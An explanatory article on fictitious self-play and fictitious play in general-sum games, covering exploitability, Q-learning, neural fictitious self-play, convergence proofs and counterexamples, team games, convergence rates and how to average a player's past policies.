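# Fictitious self-play in general-sum games: learning an average strategy and a best response together

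## Games, best responses and fictitious play

Fictitious self-play is a machine learning method for training computer players, or agents, in games where each player's best choice depends on what the others do. The agents learn by playing against each other. Each one looks for the best reply to how the others have behaved on average over the whole of training, and keeps a running average of its own replies. This average is the behaviour it ends up with. The method combines fictitious play, a procedure that game theorists have studied since about 1950, with two standard kinds of machine learning. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) introduced it and tested it on small versions of poker. A "game" here is any situation in which several decision-makers affect one another's results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information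 Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) mentions network security, energy trading and traffic control as examples.

### Games and policies

A game has players, a set of actions for each, and a rule that gives every player a numerical payoff based on everyone's choices. In the simplest games, all players act once, at the same time, and a table gives the payoffs. Poker and traffic take many steps, and the players see only part of what is going on. A player's information state is what it knows when it has to choose. In poker, that includes its own cards, the cards on the table and the betting so far, but not the opponent's hand. Heinrich and Silver assume that players have perfect recall, so an information state also includes everything the player has seen and done earlier in the game.

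A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, gives the probability of each available action in each information state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same information state, while a mixed policy randomises. Poker players need to randomise because an opponent can work out a fixed pattern of bluffing.

In a zero-sum game the payoffs always add up to zero, so one side's winnings are the other side's losses. In a general-sum game the payoffs need not add up to any constant, and the players' interests may partly conflict and partly agree. The game of Chicken is a small example. Two vehicles are on a collision course, and each driver can stay on course or leave it. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give it these payoffs, with driver 1's first in each pair:

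| | Driver 2 stays | Driver 2 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 stays** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Driver 1 leaves** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

The totals run from 0 to 12. Both drivers want to avoid the crash, and each would like the other to give way.

### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

Write π for the policies of all players together, πᵢ for player i's own policy and π₋ᵢ for everybody else's. Uᵢ(π) is the payoff player i can expect when everyone follows π. A best response for player i is a policy that earns it the most while π₋ᵢ stays fixed. There may be several. The deviation gain is what the player would add to its payoff by switching to one:

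gᵢ(π) = max over π′ᵢ of Uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(π)

It is never negative, since a player can always "switch" to the policy it already has. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies at which every player's deviation gain is zero. An ε-Nash equilibrium allows a little slack: gᵢ(π) ≤ ε for every player. Exploitability puts the whole group into one number by averaging over the n players:

exploitability(π) = (1/n) × [g₁(π) + … + gₙ(π)]

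Suppose both drivers in Chicken leave. Each gets 6 but could get 7 by staying on course, so both deviation gains are 1. The exploitability is therefore 1, and the pair of policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 1. The game has three exact equilibria. In two of them, one driver stays and gets 7 while the other leaves and gets 2. In the third, each driver stays with probability one third and expects about 4.67. Both drivers do better when they both leave than at this mixed equilibrium, even though the mixed equilibrium has an exploitability of 0. Exploitability measures how much players can gain by deviating, not how high their payoffs are, so in general-sum games a pair of policies with lower exploitability can be much worse for both players.

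A small ε also doesn't guarantee that strategies are near an equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues construct a two-player game whose only Nash equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 100, but which also has an ε-Nash equilibrium, with ε = 1, that gives each player 1. The second would still be an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 1 if the 100 were raised to a million. Allowing a small ε is still useful in practice, because with more than two players the exact equilibrium probabilities can be irrational numbers, which a computer can only approximate. Reaching an exact equilibrium may also take too much computation.

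Published exploitability figures aren't always directly comparable. Heinrich and colleagues add the two players' deviation gains, while Heinrich and Silver average them, so the same policies score half as much in the later paper. With the average, an exploitability of 0.1 in a two-player game only guarantees ε = 0.2, because one player might have the entire gain. Heinrich and Silver reverse this relation by stating that an exploitability of 2δ yields a δ-Nash equilibrium. That can't be right for an average, since the largest gain is never below the mean.

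Albrecht and colleagues suggest testing whether π is an equilibrium by computing a best response for each player, with the other players' policies held fixed, and checking whether it earns more than that player's current policy. This turns one n-player problem into n single-player problems, and in a game of many steps a single-agent learning algorithm can solve each of them. Fictitious self-play uses the same reduction during training.

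### Reinforcement learning and supervised learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It adjusts its policy to collect more reward in the long run. The standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

Q-learning is one of the best-known methods. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, it corrects the estimate:

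Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + λ × [r + γ × max over b of Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent has just found and what it had expected. The learning rate λ sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Lu and Yan (2020) note in their survey, *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems*, that the estimates converge to the right values under suitable settings, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. So the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one, and its exploration rate is how often it does so. Q-learning is also "off-policy", meaning the agent can learn about the best policy from experience gathered while following another.

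Supervised learning fits a model to labelled examples, which are inputs paired with correct outputs, so that the model can predict the output from the input. If the inputs are a player's information states and the outputs are the actions it took there, the fitted model imitates the player. If the player raised seven times out of ten in an information state, a good model gives "raise" a probability of about 0.7 there.

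### Why independent learners are unstable

The obvious way to train several agents is to give each its own reinforcement learner and let it treat the others as part of the environment. This is independent reinforcement learning. Albrecht and colleagues write out what it does to the environment of agent i:

Pr(s′ | s, aᵢ) = sum over a₋ᵢ of Pr(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s)

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all the other agents, and π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) is the product of the probabilities with which they choose them. The first factor is fixed by the rules of the game, but the second changes whenever another agent learns something. For agent i, the same action in the same state therefore leads to different results at different points in training. This is called non-stationarity. A single learner already faces a mild form of it, because its estimates depend on its own future behaviour, which is also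 changing. With several learners, the environment itself changes in a way that depends on the history of their interaction, so the Markov assumption fails and the usual convergence proofs no longer apply.

Matching pennies is a simple example of the problem. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match, and player 2 wins 1 from player 1 if they differ. Suppose the players take turns playing the best response to the other's last move. From heads–heads, player 2 switches to tails, player 1 switches to tails, player 2 switches back to heads, and player 1 does the same, which returns them to heads–heads. At every point in this loop, the loser could gain 2 by deviating, going from −1 to +1, and the winner could gain nothing, so the exploitability, averaged over the two players, is 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players show heads with probability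 1/2, and players who always respond to the last move never adopt this strategy.

Real Q-learners change more gradually than that, and they sometimes settle. Albrecht and colleagues summarise a 2010 analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes of Q-learners with infinitely small learning steps in two-player, two-action games. The analysis predicts convergence to a Nash equilibrium in some classes of game, including the one that contains matching pennies, and no convergence in others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players do best by cooperating but each is tempted to defect, the learners can keep changing their strategies chaotically and still earn more on average than they would at the equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues also ran two independent Q-learners on a foraging task in an 11-by-11 grid, with one item that either agent could collect alone and another that required both. The agents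 found the best joint policy in about 600,000 steps. Independent learning can therefore work, especially where the agents' interests mostly agree, but there is no general guarantee that it will.

### Fictitious play

Fictitious play (FP) steadies the chase by having each player respond to the others' average behaviour so far. In each round k, every player works out a best response to the others' averages, and then folds that response into its own:

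new average = (1 − 1/k) × old average + (1/k) × best response

The averaging weight α is the newest best response's share of the average, here 1/k. This choice gives all k rounds equal weight. At round 4, for example, the newest response and the three earlier ones get one quarter each. The averages also move less and less as rounds accumulate. After a thousand rounds, one more best response can shift a probability by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so each player is replying to averages that hardly change from one round to the next.

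In a one-step game, a player's average policy is the frequency of each action. In a game of many steps, it is equivalent to picking one of the player's past best responses at random, by weight, at the start of each game and following it to the end.

Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Learning in Repeated Games*, work through matching pennies in their course slides. They start each player off with made-up counts of the opponent's past actions: 1.5 heads and 2 tails for player 1, and 2 heads and 1.5 tails for player 2. The odd halves prevent ties, for which the procedure would otherwise need a rule. Because the made-up counts are worth 3.5 rounds, the averaging weight at round k is 1/(k + 3.5) instead of 1/k, a difference that soon stops mattering. Here are the first seven rounds, with the counts turned into shares:

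| Round | Player 1 plays | Player 2 plays | Share of heads in player 1's average | Share of heads in player 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | – | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 1 | tails | tails | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 2 | tails | heads | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 3 | tails | heads | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 4 | heads | heads | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5 | heads | heads | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 6 | heads | heads | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 7 | heads | tails | 0.57 | 0.62 |

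Each choice follows from the row above it. Before round 1, player 2's average leans towards tails, so player 1 shows tails to match it. Player 1's average leans towards heads, so player 2 also shows tails, to differ. Player 1's choice of tails brings player 1's average below one half, so player 2 switches to heads in round 2. By round 3, playing heads has pushed player 2's average above one half, so player 1 switches to heads in round 4.

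Seven rounds are too few to see the averages settle, and player 2's is further from one half at round 7 than it was at the start. But the play follows a regular pattern. Tails–tails lasts one round, tails–heads two, heads–heads three and heads–tails four, then tails–tails returns for five, with each run one round longer than the one before. The play never stops cycling, but the averages approach one half. Player 1's share of heads is 0.41 after 55 rounds and 0.55 after 210, and from round 5,050 onwards both players' shares stay within one percentage point of one half. Convergence is slow, since halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. The exploitability of the two averages is 0.21 after round 6 and 0.01 after round 5,050, while that of the actions played is 1 in every round.

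*Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) calls convergence "weak" when the players' average strategies approach equilibrium, and "strong" when their round-by-round behaviour does too. In matching pennies, fictitious play converges only weakly. Anyone who wants a policy to use afterwards needs only weak convergence, provided they have kept the average.

Each player acts as if the others drew their actions from a fixed distribution, independently of each other and of the past. This assumption is false while the players are learning. In the table above, a player 2 who knew the rule could predict player 1's every move and win every round. With three or more players, each player records how often each opponent takes each action, but not which actions tend to occur together. If two opponents always switch actions at the same time, the best response doesn't take this into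 account. The averages converge in two-player zero-sum games and some other classes, but not in every general-sum game. If they do converge, in any game, the limit is a Nash equilibrium.

### From Brown to neural networks

George Brown described the procedure as a way to compute the solution of a game in a RAND Corporation report, *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (1949), and published it as fictitious play in 1951. In the same year, Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved Brown's conjecture that it finds the value of any finite two-player zero-sum game. Brown had the players update in turn, but Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that later authors moved to simultaneous updates and eventually stopped mentioning the original version. For decades the method saw little large-scale use, partly because its usual form lists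 every complete plan a player could follow through the game, and the number of such plans typically grows exponentially with the size of the game. Leslie and Collins showed in 2006 that fictitious play keeps its convergence guarantees when the best responses and averages are only approximate, as long as the errors fade in a suitable way. This made it possible to use machine learning, which produces such approximations. In 2015 Heinrich and colleagues first rewrote fictitious play to work with information states instead of complete plans, and then replaced the exact computation of best responses and average strategies with learning from sampled games, which gave fictitious self-play (FSP). Heinrich and Silver followed in 2016 with neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), where both learners are neural networks and all players learn at once.

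### Two learners and a mixing probability

An agent in fictitious self-play has two policies and a learner for each. The best-response learner uses reinforcement learning, typically Q-learning, on the agent's experience of playing against the others. The average-policy learner uses supervised learning to imitate the agent's past best responses. At the start of each episode (one complete play of the game), an NFSP agent picks one of its two policies at random. It plays its current best response with probability η, called the mixing probability, and its average policy with probability 1 − η. Heinrich and Silver set η to 0.1 in their poker experiments.

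Mixing the two policies gives both learners the data they need. Fictitious play requires best responses to average behaviour, but if every agent always played its average policy, none would produce examples of its own best response, and the average-policy learner would have nothing new to imitate. If every agent always played its best response, the agents would again be responding to each other's latest policies instead of their average behaviour. With a small η, opponents meet mostly average behaviour, and occasional best-response episodes keep the average up to date. The best-response learner can use every episode because Q-learning is off-policy. The average-policy learner uses only the episodes in which the agent played its best response, since the other episodes only show the average policy it has already learned.

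## Deciding whether a general-sum game suits the method

Fictitious self-play approximates fictitious play, so the first thing to check about a game is whether fictitious play itself would converge. Game theorists have settled this for some classes of games, but for the rest there are only counterexamples and a few experiments. Even when the averages converge, they can reach an equilibrium that no player would want.

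### Games with a convergence proof

A game has the "fictitious play property" if the players' average strategies approach the set of Nash equilibria from every starting point. Robinson's theorem gives two-player zero-sum games this property. It also covers games where the two payoffs add up to some other constant, because subtracting a constant from a player's payoffs doesn't change its best response. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved the same for identical-interest games, in which any number of players all receive the same payoff. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, place these two classes at opposite ends of the range of games. Most general-sum games lie in between.

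Robinson's theorem needs the restriction to two players. Any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a third player who has no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. The first two players face the same decisions as before, so fictitious play behaves exactly as it does in the original game.

Fictitious play also converges in some small general-sum games. Berger credits Miyasawa with a 1961 proof for two-player games with two actions each, which relies on a particular tie-breaking rule. A later proof covers games where one player has two actions and the other has any number, as long as the payoffs contain no special coincidences.

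The most useful class for general-sum work is potential games. A game has a potential if a single function Φ tracks every player's incentive to switch:

Uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

With identical interests, Φ is simply the common payoff. Chicken has a potential as well, even though the drivers' interests partly conflict:

| Φ | Driver 2 stays | Driver 2 leaves |
|---|---|---|
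| **Driver 1 stays** | 0 | 2 |
| **Driver 1 leaves** | 2 | 1 |

If both drivers leave and driver 1 switches to staying, its payoff rises from 6 to 7 and Φ rises from 1 to 2. The drivers' total payoff is highest when both leave, but Φ is higher when only one does, so Φ doesn't measure how well they do together.

Any two actions of one player and any two of another give four cells, which form a loop when the players change their actions one at a time. A potential exists exactly when, around every such loop, the gains of the players making each change add up to zero. In Chicken, starting from the crash, the gains are +2, −1, +1 and −2, which add up to zero. In matching pennies, they add up to 8 or −8, depending on the direction, so there is no potential.

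A traffic game is a larger example, and it has a potential if the delay on each road depends only on how many cars use it. The potential is minus the sum, over all roads, of the delay with one car, with two cars, and so on up to the present number. A driver who changes roads removes the last term on the old road and adds one on the new road, so the sum changes by exactly the change in that driver's own delay.

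Why does a potential help? At round k, every player's average moves 1/k of the way towards a best response. Φ then changes by at least

(1/k) × [g₁(π) + … + gₙ(π)] − c/k²

The first part follows from the definition of the potential, since each player's deviation gain is also a gain in Φ. The second part accounts for all the players moving at once, with c a constant that depends on the game. The c/k² terms have a finite sum, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the exploitability stayed above some positive level, Φ would rise forever, but Φ is bounded in a finite game. The averages move too slowly for the exploitability to keep jumping back up, so it tends to zero.

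Zero-sum games have no such function to increase. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe a different argument, by Harris, for continuous-time fictitious play. In the continuous version, the sum of the two players' deviation gains falls whenever it is above zero. Ordinary fictitious play follows the continuous version more closely as its steps shrink.

### Games with changing states

In a stochastic game, also known as a Markov game, the players' actions affect both their immediate payoffs and the next state. Each state is then like a small game whose payoffs include what the players expect to receive later. Those expectations change during learning, which changes the small games, so the theorems above don't apply directly.

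Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Fictitious Play in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, combine fictitious play with Q-learning to deal with this. Each player keeps a running average of the opponent's behaviour in every state and a separate estimate of its own long-run payoffs. It updates the payoff estimates more slowly, so that the game in each state looks almost fixed while the averages adjust. The paper proves that this converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if play keeps returning to every state. The proof is difficult partly because the players' separate payoff estimates don't add up to zero during learning, which makes the game in each state temporarily general-sum.

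Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2022), in *Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller*, extended the result to identical-interest games with any number of players, provided that a single player controls the moves between states. The others still influence the payoffs. The paper also describes work on identical-interest games without a single controller, but in that work all the players share one estimate of future payoffs. Outside these classes, fictitious play need not converge to a stationary equilibrium, even in a small game. The 2020 paper mentions an example with two players, two states and two actions per state, with payoffs averaged over time.

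A game that always ends after a limited number of moves, such as a hand of poker, is easier. It can be treated as a one-step game in which each action is a complete plan for playing, so the earlier theorems cover it even when some cards are hidden.

### Shapley's game

Shapley published the best-known counterexample in 1964. It has two players with three actions each, and Ganzfried (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Fictitious Play for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Games*, uses this version:

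| | Player 2: action 1 | Player 2: action 2 | Player 2: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: action 1** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1: action 2** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: action 3** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Both players want to avoid the cells where they get 0, but they disagree about which of the other six are better. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses each action with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of 1.

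Let both players open with action 1, and let a player switch whenever another action draws level with its current one. After the first round, player 2 would rather have played action 3, which earns 2 against action 1, and switches. Player 1's action 3 is now two points behind its action 1. Against player 2's new choice, it makes up one point per round, so player 1 switches after two rounds. By then player 1 has played action 1 three times, which has put player 2's action 2 six points behind its action 3. Again the gap closes by one point per round, so player 2 waits six rounds. The longer a run lasts, the larger the lead that the next run has to wear down:

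| Player 1 plays | Player 2 plays | Length of run | Rounds so far | Player 1's average (actions 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 0.33, 0.00, 0.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 15 | 24 | 0.12, 0.00, 0.88 |
| 2 | 2 | 39 | 63 | 0.05, 0.62, 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 99 | 162 | 0.02, 0.85, 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 252 | 414 | 0.62, 0.33, 0.05 |
| 1 | 3 | 642 | 1,056 | 0.85, 0.13, 0.02 |
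| 3 | 3 | 1,635 | 2,691 | 0.33, 0.05, 0.62 |

Each run is about 2.55 times as long as the one before. The newest run therefore makes up about 61% of all rounds played, however long the game has lasted, which is enough to keep the averages cycling. In matching pennies, each run was only one round longer than the last. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, shows a similar pattern in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with runs of 6k+1, 6k+3 and 6k+5 rounds in the k-th cycle. When runs grow that slowly, the newest one makes up a shrinking share of the record, and the averages can settle.

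In Shapley's game, the exploitability of the averages is about 0.20 at the end of every run from round 162 onwards. Ganzfried ran the game for a million rounds and found that player 1's shares were 0.39, 0.06 and 0.55. Changing the tie-breaking rule doesn't help, and neither does changing the payoffs while keeping each player's order of preference. The final policy from fictitious self-play therefore depends on when training stops.

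Players can still do well when play fails to converge, though. The cycle includes no cells where both players score zero, so they share 3 points in every round, compared with an expected 2 at the equilibrium.

### Trying it without a guarantee

Most general-sum games have neither a convergence proof nor a known counterexample. Ganzfried, whose study first appeared in 2020 and came out in its published form in 2025, tested how fictitious play does there. The study generated at least 10,000 games for each combination of players and actions, with every payoff drawn at random between 0 and 1, and ran fictitious play for 10,000 rounds. These are the average values of ε, the largest deviation gain of any player:

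| Players | 3 actions each | 5 actions each | 10 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (general-sum) | 0.0008 | 0.0038 | 0.0124 |
| 3 | 0.0075 | 0.0224 | 0.0557 |
| 4 | 0.0195 | 0.0464 | 0.0666 |
| 5 | 0.0330 | 0.0545 | 0.0434 (1,000 rounds) |

Ganzfried compared fictitious play with counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind several superhuman poker programs, which favours actions that the player regrets not having taken. Fictitious play came closer to equilibrium in ten of these twelve settings and tied in the other two. In two-player zero-sum games, counterfactual regret minimisation came closer in two of three settings. Ganzfried also tested nine families of five-player games from a standard generator, where fictitious play came closer in six and tied in three. Its average error in these families ranged from about 0.00002, in families that included congestion games, to 0.023,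 in games where the players' payoffs tend to move in opposite directions.

These numbers are encouraging, but an average can be good even if the method fails completely in a minority of games, and games with random payoffs may not be much like the ones people want to solve. For a particular game, it is safer to compute the deviation gains.

Restarts are another option. In *Fictitious Play with Maximin Initialization* (2022), Ganzfried ran fictitious play from several starting points and kept the result with the smallest ε, which in some cases cut the error tenfold. The later study applied random restarts to Shapley's game, and 33,403 of 100,000 starts reached an ε below 0.0001.

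That figure is almost exactly a third because each player is equally likely to open with any of its three actions, which gives a one-in-three chance of starting on a cell worth nothing. Suppose player 1 opens with action 1 and player 2 with action 2. Their next best responses are actions 2 and 3, then 3 and 1, then 1 and 2 again. The players cycle through these three pairs forever, all of them worth nothing, and use every action equally often, so their average strategies approach 1/3 on each action. The restarts do find the equilibrium, but through play in which both players earn zero in every round.

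### Averages that hide collisions

The same thing can happen in a much simpler game that has a convergence proof. Two drivers set off at the same time every day, and each can take road A or road B. Both get 1 if they take different roads and 0 if they take the same one, so this is an identical-interest game.

Suppose each driver starts with a made-up record of the other's trips: 1 on A and 1.5 on B. Each expects the other to take B, so both take A and collide. The records are now 2 and 1.5, so both take B and collide again. Then the records are 2 and 2.5, and both go back to A. They collide every day, always on the road with fewer recorded trips so far. They would still collide every day if the second driver started with a slightly different record, such as 1 and 1.3.

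Meanwhile, each driver's average strategy approaches taking each road half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, since neither road is better against a driver who tosses a coin. The exploitability of the average strategies tends to zero, consistent with the theorem, but the drivers earn nothing. Either of them could have earned 0.5 a day by taking road A every time.

If each driver instead draws a road from its average policy independently, they collide only half the time and earn 0.5 each on average. Agents in fictitious self-play use their average policies this way, so the finished policies do better than the record of best responses would suggest. They still earn only half as much as the two equilibria in which each driver has a road to itself. In Chicken, two drivers who start with the same record both stay on course and crash in a third of rounds, earning 4 each on average. Sampling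 their average policies independently cuts crashes to one in nine rounds and raises the average payoff to about 4.67 each.

The drivers must differ in some way to end up making different choices. In Brown's original version, the players update in turn, so driver 2 sees that driver 1 has taken A and chooses B, and both keep those choices. Random variation in training can also separate them, because once one driver's average leans towards A and the other's towards B, their best responses strengthen the split. Foster and Young (1996), in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, found that players who eventually forget past actions and make small random errors coordinate in the long run with probability one.

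Foster and Young also found coordination games where ordinary fictitious play may never reach an equilibrium. Their best-known example has eight actions per player. Ganzfried tried 100,000 random starts on it, and only 182 led to a solution. The players in that game want to coordinate, but their payoffs aren't identical, so Monderer and Shapley's theorem doesn't guarantee convergence.

If behaviour during training matters too, *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* offers an adapted procedure whose round-by-round behaviour also approaches the set of Nash equilibria in every game with the fictitious play property. That behaviour can still approach the coin-toss equilibrium, however.

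### Teams

Team games are easily mistaken for two-player zero-sum games. Even when two teams have exactly opposed interests, Robinson's theorem doesn't apply if every member learns separately, because each member then counts as a separate player.

Xu, Liang and colleagues (2023) built a game in *Fictitious Cross-Play* to show what can go wrong. Two teams have N members each, and every member chooses 0 or 1. If neither team is all 0s, a team's score is its number of 1s minus the other team's. An all-0 team beats an all-1 team by a fixed amount much smaller than N, and beats any other team by a tiny amount for each 1 that team chose.

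With 100 members per team and a prize of 10, the score is 0 if everybody plays 1. A single member who switches to 0 loses the team a point, so nobody gains by switching alone, and this is a Nash equilibrium for the individual players. But if all 100 members of a team switch together, the team wins 10. Everybody playing 0 is the only outcome where neither team can gain by changing its members' actions together. Xu and colleagues call this outcome a global equilibrium and the one where everybody plays 1 a local equilibrium.

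Fictitious self-play provably can't reach the global equilibrium if, for every team member, the chance that all its teammates play 0 starts below a threshold, about 1 in 121 in this example. With random starting policies and large teams, that chance almost always starts below the threshold. The same holds for any learning rule that keeps shifting towards an action that has always had the better record.

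A four-player version of rock-paper-scissors gives the same result on a smaller scale. A team of two plays rock if both members choose 0, scissors if both choose 1, and paper if they differ. When both teams are playing scissors, a player who switches alone changes their team's move to paper, which loses. Both teammates would have to switch together to reach rock, which wins. In the experiments, fictitious self-play settled on scissors and stayed there.

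The paper's remedy is to train a second set of policies, called counter policies, alongside the main one. Each counter policy learns to beat fixed past versions of the main policy. Because those opponents don't change, teammates find joint moves more easily. The main policy then trains against the counter policies as well as itself. In a three-against-three grid battle, this method reduced estimated exploitability to 10.6, compared with 21.2 for fictitious self-play and 28.7 for plain self-play.

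### Three or more players

With three or more players, keeping a separate average for each one can also lead to bad predictions. Suppose a tow-truck operator joins the example of the two drivers who collide every day. The operator can wait by the roads, which pays 2 if there is a collision and nothing otherwise, or take another job that always pays 1.2. According to the separate averages, each driver takes each road half the time, so a collision would have probability one half and waiting would be worth 1. The operator therefore takes the other job every day, even though waiting would have paid 2 each time.

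A record of the drivers' joint actions would have shown this, but such records lead to a different solution concept. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, explain that if all players use "no-regret" methods, the average of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A no-regret method earns a long-run average payoff at least as good as that of any fixed action. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the players' actions may depend on each other, and no player could gain by committing in advance to a single action. Fictitious play isn't a no-regret method, as the drivers' example showed.

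### How long convergence takes

A convergence theorem is useless in practice if convergence takes too many rounds. For two-player zero-sum games, Robinson's argument gives only a very weak bound. If the players have m and n actions, the error after t rounds is at most of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)), or t^(−1/18) when each has ten actions. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/2) in every such game, as it does in matching pennies. At that rate, halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

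Karlin's conjecture is now known to be false. In 2014 Daskalakis and Pan found games with n actions where the rate can be as slow as t^(−1/n), but only if every tie is broken in the way that slows convergence most. This left open whether the conjecture holds with a fixed tie-breaking rule or without ties. In 2025 Wang showed that it does not, using a ten-action game that has no ties after the first round and converges at a rate of t^(−1/3).

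Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono went further in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (November 2026). For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first round. Halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds with 20 actions, where the rate is t^(−1/4), and 256 times as many with 76 actions, where it is t^(−1/8). So no single power of t bounds the error in all zero-sum games. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

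Karlin's rate holds in some classes, including generalised rock-paper-scissors with suitable starting points and tie-breaking, but nobody has yet found a general description of the games where it holds. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes in its survey of known rates that the continuous-time version is faster, with an error of order 1/T after time T.

Fictitious play can converge far more slowly in potential games. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, constructed a two-player identical-interest game whose non-zero payoffs form a spiral. With six actions each, the payoffs run from 1 to 11 in steps of 1. The players start at 1, and each cell before the last has only one better cell in its row or column. The better action gains only one point per round on the current action, whose lead built up over an entire earlier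 run of rounds at one cell. Each run therefore lasts several times as long as the one before, and the multiple itself keeps growing. Under any tie-breaking rule, the number of rounds needed grows at least as fast as 4ⁿ × ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴ for n actions, which is about 3 × 10³⁰ at n = 20.

Convergence can be even slower with many players. Anagnostides and colleagues constructed potential games with n players and only two actions each, where the number of rounds needed grows doubly exponentially in n. They designed these games as worst cases, and in Ganzfried's study, play in congestion games came very close to equilibrium within 10,000 rounds. But according to *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play*, nearly every class of games where the method converges includes some in which exponentially many rounds pass before anybody plays an equilibrium action.

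### Questions to ask of a game

- How many separate learners are there, and do their payoffs add up to a constant? With exactly two learners and a constant sum, the averages converge. Count the members of a team separately if they learn separately.
- Does the game have a potential? Check the loops of four cells, on a small version of the game if the full one is too large. If they all add up to zero, the averages will reach some equilibrium.
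- Does the game have a fixed limit on its length? If it can go on indefinitely and the players' actions change the state, look for a theorem about stochastic games specifically.
- If no theorem applies, is it possible to estimate the deviation gains? Track them during training, because a cycle like Shapley's shows up as exploitability that stops falling while the averages keep moving. Several starting points are better than one.
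- Do the players have to take different roles, or move together? If so, let them draw from their average policies independently and measure the payoffs as well as the exploitability.
- Would several players gain by changing their policies jointly? Test for this by training a joint best response for each team against fixed opponents.
- Are some equilibria much worse than others? Decide beforehand what payoff would be acceptable.
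- How small does the error have to be? Measure how many extra rounds it takes to halve the exploitability on a small version of the game before paying for a large run.

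## Learning a player's average behaviour from its own record

In a one-step game, an agent can find its average policy by counting how often it has chosen each action. This is harder in games with many steps, because an agent's past best responses differ both in the actions they take in a state and in how often they reach it.

### Why averaging state by state fails

Suppose a card player first decides whether to fold or stay in and, after staying in, chooses between calling and raising. The player has two past policies with equal weight. Policy 1 stays in with probability 0.9 and then always calls. Policy 2 stays in with probability 0.1 and then always raises.

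At the second decision, a plain average of the two gives calling and raising a probability of one half each. But over 100 games, 50 with each policy, policy 1 reaches that decision 45 times and policy 2 only 5 times. The player therefore calls in 45 of the 50 games where it has the choice, which is 90%. The two kinds of average lead to quite different play:

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
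| **Picking policy 1 or 2 for each whole game** | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **Averaging state by state** | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An opponent who trained against the second row would prepare for five times as many raises as the player really makes.

The correct formula weights each policy by its probability of reaching the state. For past policies β₁ and β₂ with weights w₁ and w₂, the average policy takes action a in state s with probability

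[w₁ × x₁(s) × β₁(s, a) + w₂ × x₂(s) × β₂(s, a)] / [w₁ × x₁(s) + w₂ × x₂(s)]

Here x₁(s) is the product of the probabilities that policy 1 gives to the player's own actions on the way to s. The cards and the opponents' choices also affect whether the game reaches s, but their effect is the same for both policies, so it cancels out. In the example, the probability of calling is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

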